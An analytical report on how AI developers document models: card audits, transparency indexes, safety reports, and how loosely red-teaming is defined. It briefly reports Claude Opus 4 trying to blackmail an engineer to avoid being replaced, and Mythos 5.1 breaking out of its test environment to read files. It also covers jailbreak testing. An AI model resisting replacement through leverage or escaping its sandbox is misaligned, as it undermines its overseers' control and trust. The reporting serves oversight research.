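Weighting datasets by downloads better shows what a typical user finds, while counting each dataset once better shows whether producers follow the norm. By the second measure, most did not. Weighting by downloads can also hide serious cases, since a dataset with 50 downloads might still be used to train a system that screens patients. Download counts are also imprecise. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal, deduplicated records because the public figures are less exact.

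A complete dataset card isn't necessarily a good one. Yang and colleagues counted a section as complete if it had the expected heading and some text. Even in the 100 most popular cards, the section on limitations and biases made up only 2.1% of the words. Five doctoral students also graded a random sample of 150 cards on a scale from 0 to 5. The description of the dataset scored highest, with an average of 2.92, while guidance on using the dataset averaged 1.14.

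### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer audits cover a far larger site. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, started with 2.94 million model records and examined the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They ran software that turns a model's page into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a system, and recorded which fields the software could fill.

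| Information | Share of the 97,940 models |
|---|---|
| License | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |

The software found no statement of intended use and no ethical considerations for any model, probably because of a fault in the software. Other audits regularly find such statements. For example, a keyword check in *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The software may also have missed some limitations and safety warnings, so the low figures in the table are best read as minimums.

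The 16.7% for limitations is close to the 17.4% that Liang and colleagues found in 2022, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 2022 figure is a share of all cards, including those of models that almost nobody used, while the 2026 figure covers only the most used 3% of models, where documentation ought to be better. This makes it hard to argue that developers have become much more open about limitations, though differences in method could obscure some progress.

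The results for licenses and datasets also depend heavily on which models an audit includes. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier audit of 159,000 models by Pepe and colleagues, in which only 32% specified a license and 14% disclosed their training datasets. Developers who document one thing tend to document others. Erfan and colleagues found documented limitations for 49% of the models in their own sample that linked to a paper and named a dataset, but for only 7% of those that did neither.

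Nearly all of the site's most downloaded models now have a card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on January 11, 2026. They found cards for 498 of them and safety-specific content for 376, or 75.2%. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with a model. Alibaba had published one for its Qwen models, which made up almost a fifth of the 500, but the models' cards and licenses didn't mention it.

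Chae and colleagues detected safety content by counting keywords, which is a poor measure of its quality. They complained that many developers warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying how they tested it, which failures they saw or what kind of attack would trigger them. They thought users could do little with such a warning.

Chae and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between a model's downloads and the number of these keywords in its card. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google using many safety terms and Qwen few. Liang and colleagues had found that popular models have better cards, but they compared the top 100 with tens of thousands of other models, most of them obscure, whereas Chae and colleagues looked only within the top 500. Bhat and colleagues had likewise found no significant difference between the top 100 and the next 270.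 Well-known models have better cards than obscure ones, but among well-known models the developer's habits seem to matter more than popularity.

Two smaller studies found that the newer cards still favor technical detail. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% of 100 cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs, while several categories important for transparency appeared in fewer than half. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 43 ethical requirements, drawn mostly from published guidelines. Five cards were for models trending on the site and five for models that earlier studies had praised. All ten covered the quality of the data, training or results. Only one explained measures to make the model safer, and none explained how the developers had protected the model from attack or protected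 the privacy of people in the data.

Chae and colleagues want a standard safety card that states which other models influenced a model and how the model behaves under realistic misuse. They consider the objection that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, are often expensive and inform almost no one. They reply that model cards are for technically skilled developers, who can use them. Two other studies are relevant to this reply. One examines whether developers prefer models with good cards, and the other examines what developers ask when a card is inadequate.

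### Whether a better card attracts users

Well-documented models have more downloads, but this could be because developers document models more carefully when they are already popular. Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to find out. They chose 42 models from 2021 and 2022 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded but had either no model card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

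The researchers added the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged. Subtracting the change in downloads for this control group from the change for the models with new cards removes any trend that affected both groups equally.

Downloads of the first batch of 26 models rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group, so the new cards made no visible difference. Downloads of the second batch of 16 models rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the control group didn't change significantly.

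The researchers decided when each card appeared, so the rise in the second batch can't be explained by developers documenting models that were already becoming popular. This makes the experiment better evidence of cause than any comparison of existing cards. But the two batches gave different results, and with only 16 models in the second, a surge of interest in one or two of them could have produced much of the increase. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have masked an effect in the first batch, but this explanation is weak because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the control group too.

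The experiment also doesn't show which part of a card attracts users. Instructions for running a model might attract them, while a frank list of its failures might put them off. Download counts don't show whether people used the models more appropriately, either. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomized studies. Until someone runs one, it remains plausible but unproven that spending 40 minutes on a card benefits the developer.

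### What users ask when the card falls short

Users miss information when developers leave model cards incomplete, and they cannot always get it by asking. Hugging Face lets people post questions on a model's page. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025) collected 11,278 discussions containing questions, up to January 2024. Half of the questions that received a reply got it within a day or so, but 28.8% of the discussions were still open with no response. Questions that went unanswered for 24 hours were unlikely to get an answer at all.

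The researchers then checked a random sample of 419 questions and found that the answers to 178 of them, or 42.5%, would belong in a standard model card. People asked how a developer had trained a model, what data it had learned from, and whether they could use it commercially. This is an upper estimate of the share of questions that better cards would prevent, because a developer may not know the answer or may refuse to give it. In 22 cases, the answer was already in the card and the user had missed it.

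The remaining 241 questions had no obvious place in the standard form. The largest group, 82 questions, was about how to use the model, such as how to load it or phrase a request, and another 19 were about the hardware it needs. Toma and colleagues recommend adding sections on both. Yang and colleagues had made a similar suggestion for dataset cards, a third of which contained usage instructions that weren't part of the template.

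None of the 178 questions belonged under ethical considerations, and only one was about results for combinations of groups, such as older women. The people posting were mostly trying to get a model to work. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring model is unlikely to know which model it was, and even less likely to post a question on its page. Developers who respond to their users will therefore get many requests for training details and licenses, but almost none for the sections they most often leave out.

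## Safety reports by the large developers

Auditors have asked the large developers for more than a model card with the right headings, because these companies can afford to document their models and most of the best-known ones have promised to publish safety reports.

### What developers report about social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviews what developers published with 186 model releases between 2018 and 2025, 155 of them by companies. It looks for evaluations of seven impacts: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across demographic groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It scores each report from 0 to 3 on each impact.

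| Score | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the impact, or only generic remarks |
| 1 | A vague statement, such as that the developer checks for the problem |
| 2 | A concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little about the method |
| 3 | Enough about the method and context for a reader to understand the result |

A report could also earn 1 point for environmental and financial costs if it gave technical details, such as the type of chip and the training time, that would let a reader estimate those costs.

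The most common score was zero. Developers covered sensitive content more often than any other impact, but half of the reports had nothing on it. About 67% had nothing on bias, 83% on privacy, and 92% on the people who label data and moderate content.

Reuel and colleagues also collected 248 sources published after the models' release, mostly third-party papers and leaderboards. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, while the developers' own averaged 0.77. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because a researcher who publishes a paper on bias in chatbots is scored only on bias, while a developer who reports only on bias also gets zeros for the other six topics. Without the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7, so missing topics account for roughly half of the difference and vague reporting for the rest.

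Outsiders can't fill all of the gaps either. Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluations of working conditions for data labelers and moderators. An outsider can test a model for stereotypes by using it, but only the developer knows whom it hired and what it paid them.

The scores are fairly reliable. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items, gave identical scores for 85% of them and differed by more than one point on only 4%. But the scores measure how much detail a report gave, not the quality of the evaluation, so a company could earn 3 points for a badly designed test that it described in full.

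### A decline since 2022

Reuel and colleagues published average scores for each quarter. When combined by year, with each quarter weighted by its number of releases, these scores decline, most steeply for environmental costs.

| Year | Releases | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | All seven impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
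| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

A changing mix of developers could explain part of this. Academic groups averaged 1.50 on environmental costs and nonprofits 1.33, compared with 0.59 for companies, so the average will fall if companies account for more of the releases.

But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported in detail on bias in its early language models, OPT, the first Llama and Llama 2, but made only vague remarks about it for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines, and some developers admitted in interviews that these subjects had become a lower priority. Because the scoring rule was the same for old and new models, a tougher standard can't explain these declines.

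The trend partly reversed in the third quarter of 2025, when the average for all seven impacts rose from 0.28 to 0.66. The score for bias more than tripled, from 0.32 to 1.09, and the score for sensitive content rose from 0.55 to 1.36. Environmental reporting kept falling, from 0.27 to 0.18. The quarter had only 11 releases, too few to call this a recovery, and four thorough reports on bias would have been enough to produce the new bias average.

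Reuel and colleagues excluded tests for help with biological weapons and similar dangers, so a company could also score low on these seven impacts while still evaluating its models. A company that moved its evaluators from stereotypes to bioweapons would seem to have become less open even if it published just as much. Some of the decline may therefore reflect a change in what developers think a safety report is for, though people who wanted results broken down by group are still worse off.

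### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of openness among AI companies also fell in 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products.) The indicators cover the data, labor and computing power that went into a company's main model, the model itself, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023.

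| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Much of the fall occurred because the researchers scored a different set of companies in 2025 than in 2024. The average for the nine companies in the table, which they scored in both years, fell from 55 to 49, a drop of 6 points rather than 17. Four companies that were new in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. Several high scorers had dropped out, including the research collaboration BigCode, which had led in 2024 with 85.

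The six companies that appear in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. As a group they kept some of their early gains, although Meta and OpenAI scored lower in 2025 than in 2023. Seven of the nine companies in the table lost points between 2024 and 2025, and large gains by the other two, IBM and Writer, kept the average for the nine from falling further.

The indicators changed even more than the companies. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same in 2025. Wan and colleagues adapted 36 from older ones and wrote 55 new ones. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. It also has to publish the code and prompts to get credit for a reproducible evaluation.

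However, a few indicators became easier to meet. Companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each type of data, and they can earn some points by explaining that a supplier holds the information. Without rescoring the 2025 disclosures on the old indicators, nobody can say how much of the remaining 6-point fall reflects less openness.

The researchers also changed how they gathered information, from searching for it themselves in 2023 to asking companies to submit reports in 2024. Companies responded by publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the apparent progress in 2024 came from asking companies more directly than before.

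Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies in 2025 and received reports from seven, down from 14 in 2024. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

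The researchers compiled reports for six companies that had not submitted one. Those six averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the seven that took part. Companies willing to write a report are probably already more open, but they also have more chances to earn points because their staff know where the information is. Anthropic didn't submit a report but outscored Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which did.

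Auditors can also overlook information that companies have published. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search for information on the six companies that didn't submit reports. On average, the agent found more relevant information than the researchers on 13 indicators per company, and less on eight. The researchers had to check its findings by hand because some only looked relevant. A zero in any of these audits means that nobody found a disclosure, though one may exist.

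### Information that companies stopped disclosing

The clearest evidence of decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before, because neither new indicators nor new companies can explain these cases. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation used to train its main model (6 × 10²³ operations), the energy this took (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions (an estimated 2 to 300 tons). In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures for its new model, although it remained one of the most open companies in the index.

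Meta became vaguer about bias but continued to report emissions. In its model card for Llama 4, it estimates that training produced 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases. Wan and colleagues found that ten of the 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed no key information on the environmental impact of building their models.

Companies have become more open about security. In 2023, the companies at the White House promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a stolen copy. According to an earlier audit cited by Wan and colleagues, 11 of the 16 companies that eventually signed the commitments had published nothing about protecting weights by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights, some because the researchers had asked.

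Together, the audits show a moderate decline in openness among established companies and some clear reductions in disclosure on particular subjects, especially bias and the environment. They don't support the impression that companies in general became almost a third less open in a single year.

### Reports that come late or not at all

A company that wants to sell a model has a good reason to publish the model's capabilities at release, but less reason to publish its risks. The index shows a large difference in how much companies disclose about each.

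| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

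AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the four developers in the index that tested for risks before release and published the results on time. Google, whose main model in the index was Gemini 2.5, was not among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had become the standard example of a late safety report.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and presented it as its most intelligent model. It published benchmark scores but no model card, although it had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. In early April, a Google executive, Tulsee Doshi, told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental" and would publish a card once the model was generally available. By then, anyone could use the model for free in the Gemini app. The six-page card appeared about three weeks after the release. Critics noted that it didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework,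 Google's own policy on severe risks.

Google, like OpenAI with GPT-4.1, argued that the norm didn't cover a particular release. But Google had a weaker case. It had called the model its best, so it couldn't claim that the model was behind the frontier and relied on the word "experimental" instead. That label might justify delaying a safety report if only a few testers have access. Once the general public can use the model, people are exposed to its risks whatever the company calls it.

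An audit can miss late publication. When a developer had updated its documentation, Reuel and colleagues scored the latest version, assuming it would be more complete. This is reasonable for measuring content, but a company gets the same score whether it completes its report at release or months later. Google had the highest average of the well-known developers in their audit, at 1.30.

Chinese developers publish far fewer safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 specific models, nine of which had one by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story on the review.

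| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for the specific model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some other safety disclosure, by subtraction | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

These figures don't show how much testing the companies did, since they could have tested their models privately. Some evidence suggests that Chinese models undergo tests whose results never reach the public in a usable form. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, describes the work of CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government. In July 2025 the institute released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Its tests have identified high safety and security risks, but it anonymizes most of the results, so a buyer usually can't tell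 which models have them.

The count also weights every release equally. Nine companies will have released many small variants over more than five years, and a count of flagship models alone might look better. SemiAnalysis's figures are hard to compare with those for American companies because the transparency index covers only one main model per company.

Of the nine companies, only Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, Z.ai at the summit and MiniMax later. Most of the nine had made no comparable international pledge to report on their models, so the 813 undocumented releases are better evidence of how rarely these companies follow the norm than of a gap between what they endorse and what they do.

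### What the longest system cards contain

Some companies publish no safety reports, and others publish very long ones. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 has 319. The effort needed to produce a report that long suggests that safety documentation is not only for show.

These cards also contain some unflattering findings. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, from May 2025, describes an invented scenario in which Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant at a company, learned from emails that an engineer about to replace it was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. The finding made headlines around the world, and nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the experiment if the company hadn't published it. OpenAI likewise discloses when it considers a model highly capable in biology or cybersecurity,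 which invites scrutiny of its safeguards.

But a long card can leave out whole subjects. The table below shows the share of available points that four companies earned on each topic in the transparency index. The scores are based on everything the companies had disclosed about their main models in 2025, not just their cards.

| Topic | Anthropic (Claude 4) | OpenAI (o3) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | IBM (Granite 3.3) |
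|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| How the company got its data | 25% | 8% | 33% | 100% |
| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Basic facts about the model | 25% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Anthropic and OpenAI were fairly open about risks and safeguards but disclosed almost nothing about what went into their models. Wan and colleagues remark that model cards and technical reports generally lack essential information about the model, such as its size and architecture. These were among the first things Mitchell and colleagues asked for. A system card can therefore describe hundreds of tests but omit facts that would take only a few lines in a traditional model card.

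Length also does little to help outsiders check what a company reports. Of the 13 companies, only IBM published the code and prompts for its risk tests, and no company did so for the tests of its safeguards. For Claude 4 and o3, readers could see the developer's scores and often a description of the method, but could not rerun the tests. Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold test materials. Publishing questions about making pathogens could be dangerous, and later models might learn the answers to any published test during training. These reasons don't apply to many ordinary tests for bias or unsafe advice.

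None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the questions they used to test capabilities. If a model was trained on the questions, a high score may show only that it memorized the answers. This problem affects capability results in even the longest report, and only the developer has the data needed to rule out memorization.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, so a company can disclose nearly everything the researchers ask for and stay in business. IBM even disclosed that its model cost about $10 million. But a frontier developer might reply that IBM has less to lose, since rivals would gain little from copying a model that cost so little to build. IBM also sells to businesses that want assurance about where its data came from. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models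 thought to have used the most.

A safety researcher can use 319 pages of results, but a hospital administrator with an afternoon to choose a model may find a good two-page model card more useful. Important omissions are also easy to miss in a long report.

### Grades from a panel of experts

It is hard to tell a serious evaluation from a poor one on the same topic with a checklist. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgment instead. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from model cards, research papers, benchmark results and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. It organized the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged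 their grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three scored higher on sharing information (B+ for Anthropic, B- for the other two) than on assessing risks (C+ each), so even the companies that publish the most didn't convince the panel that their testing was good enough. Four companies' overall grades had fallen since the previous edition, in winter 2025, and only Meta's had risen.

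Grades can be compared from year to year more reliably than transparency index scores, because 35 of the 37 indicators carried over. The two new ones cover military uses of AI and how companies respond to harmful incidents. The grades are harder to check, however, because each expert decided how to weight each indicator and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether the seven experts largely agreed or whether a C is the average of an A and several Ds. For the transparency index, two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89% of them.

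Some of the indicators also measure something other than safety. A company's record on information sharing includes whether it answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A developer could publish excellent safety reports and reasonably disagree with that demand. Because the experts choose their own weights, nobody outside the panel knows how much these indicators affected the grades.

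The three assessments differ on who does best, partly because they cover different years but mainly because they measure different things.

| Developer | Detail on social impacts, 0 to 3 (Reuel and colleagues) | Transparency index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 41 | C |
| Meta | 1.18 | 31 | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 32 | F |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 35 | C |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 46 | C+ |
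| Alibaba | 0.33 | 26 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 18 | F |
| xAI | 0.00 | 14 | F |

Anthropic leads this group in both indexes but ranks fifth of the eight on social impacts, where it scored zero for environmental costs and 0.11 for privacy. It gives much of its attention to catastrophic risks, which Reuel and colleagues left out and the Future of Life Institute emphasizes. Google, by contrast, gave the most detail on social impacts but was late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An auditor could cite either company as the good example, depending on which safety norm is being assessed.

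The assessments are much more consistent in which companies they rank lowest. Mistral and xAI come last or close to last on all three measures, although both signed the Seoul commitments.

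## Red-teaming: an agreed word without an agreed content

The 2023 White House pledges committed companies to red-teaming but didn't define it. Without an agreed definition of red-teaming, it isn't obvious that anyone can fail to do it.

Everyone who uses the term does mean a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, so a company that attempts nothing breaks the norm. The pledges also promised internal and external testing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of people in the field in which 98% of respondents agreed that leading labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Beyond that, an afternoon's work by one contractor and half a year's work by a team of specialists both count as red-teaming. A developer can therefore satisfy the norm with very little work, and customers who hear only that a company red-teamed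 its model learn almost nothing about how safe it is.

### From war games to chatbots

Armies and religious bodies had versions of red-teaming centuries ago. By the 1960s, according to Feffer and colleagues, the US military was using the name "red team" for people who modeled the Soviet Union's behavior, while a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the method, modeling an attacker to work out which weaknesses that attacker could use. They distinguish this from penetration testing, in which hired experts actively look for ways into a computer system. Some security writers also insisted that red-teaming "is not an audit", because treating it as one could lead people to share less about possible weaknesses.

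When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. As the term spread, its meaning widened. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that it still often concerns a model's security, but increasingly also means provoking the model into undesired or incorrect responses.

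AI red-teaming dropped several elements of the older practice. A military red team played a particular enemy, but AI testers are often told only to find "harmful" behavior, not who would want to cause it or what resources they would have. Testing also became narrower. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticizes AI developers for looking mainly for technical flaws in models and making little use of what security specialists have learned over decades. Follow-up became optional too. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organizations, recommends that they define their goals, match them to practical threats and decide in advance how they will report and mitigate what they find.

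The wider meaning is useful because it covers harms that involve no enemy, such as a chatbot giving a sick person dangerous advice. A strict military definition would exclude them. But testers with no particular adversary in mind need some other way to decide what to look for and when to stop, and the word "red-teaming" doesn't specify one.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues objected that this left open which flaws to look for, who should take part, what resources they should have and how they should report the results. They asked whether red-teaming was a practice that regulators could build rules around or "a vague practice better suited to rallying than to rule-making". The order also required some developers to share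 their red-team results with the government, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked at what developers were calling red-teaming and found public reports on six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, Anthropic's on the first two versions of Claude, and the event at DEF CON, which covered models from various companies. The exercises differed in almost every respect.

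| Aspect | Range across the six exercises |
|---|---|
| Goal | From specific risks to national security to "harmful" behavior in general |
| Rounds | From a single round to repeated rounds, with early results guiding later ones |
| Testers | Hand-picked experts, crowdworkers, conference visitors or other language models |
| Time | From 30–50 minutes per task to six or seven months |
| Access | From the ordinary interface to versions without safeguards or the model's full parameters |
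| Publication | From no examples of harmful output to a dataset of 38,961 attacks |

These choices affected what the testers found. Crowdworkers with little time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so the harder kinds might go untested. A very large number of recorded attacks may therefore cover only a few risks. Experts concentrated on different risks and explored them in more detail, but the choice of experts could bias which risks got attention.

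Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks. They classed 69 as covering only outputs whose harmfulness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 as covering only outputs that nobody would defend, such as leaked private information. They thought the disputed harms got too much attention. That conclusion depends on how the harms are sorted, and they counted instructions for building a bomb as disputed because some people may find them acceptable in certain contexts. A better-supported complaint is that the papers made incompatible assumptions about the attacker. Some assumed an attacker who could only type questions, while others assumed one who could tamper with the training data.

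They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. They still saw some value in the exercises. In all six, testers found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and companies may have done better work in private. But outsiders often couldn't tell whether developers had fixed the problems. When the US standards agency NIST asked for public comments on red-teaming, even companies with experience of it wanted more concrete guidance.

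None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release a model. This is weak evidence that red-teaming doesn't stop releases, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching for published reports and news stories, and a company that shelved a model after a bad test might never have told anyone.

Much of this has since changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on threat modeling, or working out who might misuse a system and how. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the nonprofit Apollo Research. The vocabulary has also become more precise. In a card from earlier in 2026, Anthropic listed external testing, expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task when a model helps them, under separate headings.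 The largest developers now disclose far more than they did in 2023, but each still decides for itself what to include.

### What a reader needs to know

Readers can judge a red-teaming exercise without agreeing on what the term means if they know who tested the model, for how long, with what access and for which harms, what the testers found, what the developer fixed and which problems remained. Most of these items appear in a longer list of questions that Feffer and colleagues wrote for red teams to answer before, during and after a test.

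The same result can mean different things depending on what access the testers had. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models solved the institute's hardest simulated network attack, on a network where the designers had planted no way in. AISI had tested them with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and it warned that the results don't reflect what the public versions would do. Without that detail, a reader could conclude that OpenAI was selling models that would carry out such attacks.

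Time and scope matter most when testers report that they found little. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that the worst behavior found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. Finding no dangerous flaw in six months is much more reassuring than finding none in an afternoon. If a report doesn't mention a harm, readers can't tell whether the model is safe in that respect or whether nobody looked.

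The table below applies the list to three accounts of testing from 2026. The first is the paragraph on jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions) in OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. The second is a brief account in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 of something an outside tester noticed. The third is the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, which published it separately from OpenAI's system card.

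| What a reader needs | GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks | Mythos 5.1, outside finding | GPT-6.2 Astra, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Internal and external testers, unnamed | "A partner" | SecureBio |
| For how long | Not stated | Not stated | October 26 to November 13 |
| With what access | Not stated | Not stated | Versions with safeguards on, partly off and fully off |
| Which harms | Jailbreaks, including in longer interactions | Not stated | Biological misuse |
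| What they found | More robust than GPT-5.6 Sol; no individual findings | Model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it | An early version rarely refused one kind of hazardous request |
| What the developer fixed | Model retested against earlier jailbreaks | Not stated | An updated version refused every such request |
| What remained | Not stated | Incident rated low severity | High capability, so safety depends on the safeguards |

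The comparison is harsh on the two companies, because a summary can't include everything and both cards have long chapters behind their summaries. Elsewhere, OpenAI published a figure that helps with the last row. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might have stopped some of the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. Readers can often find such details, but they have to know what to look for and piece the answer together from several documents.

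SecureBio's report shows much more clearly how a test can change a product. The evaluators got access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, the model had refused only 2.1% of requests on a test about screening DNA orders, where earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused 100%. The versions with full safeguards had always refused every request, so the flaw was in a backup layer. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

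SecureBio describes this work as a pre-release assessment. It was mostly standard tests, with some manual probing by virologists. It would count as red-teaming under the executive order's definition but perhaps not under a stricter one, and a reader who knows the seven facts has little need to decide whether it qualifies. A bigger problem is that customers who adopted the model in its first week had neither SecureBio's report nor AISI's cybersecurity results. AISI published its results on December 1, and SecureBio published its report on December 2, fifteen days after the release.

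### What companies disclose about outside testers

Reports as detailed as SecureBio's are unusual. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside testing of frontier models as of December 2025 and found public reporting sparse and inconsistent. System cards often mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms and gave little detail about their methods. Google DeepMind often referred to outside assessments without naming the assessors, and it was usually unclear whether the assessors were free to discuss their work.

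Testers usually work under confidential contracts that they negotiate separately with each company. Brundage and colleagues report that testers rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch and often had only days to finish. Most could send questions to a model and read its answers but could not inspect its internal workings or training data. Some faced strict limits on how many questions they could send, or found that the company had updated the model halfway through, which made their earlier results useless. Companies often declined to rule out training on the testers' questions, which could spoil later tests.

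Some of this evidence comes from the direct experience of Brundage and the other researchers. Several of them work for organizations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research. They are well placed to know what the contracts contain, but they also have an interest in getting more access and work. Their account agrees with the 2025 transparency index, in which most companies didn't disclose whom they had hired to evaluate risks.

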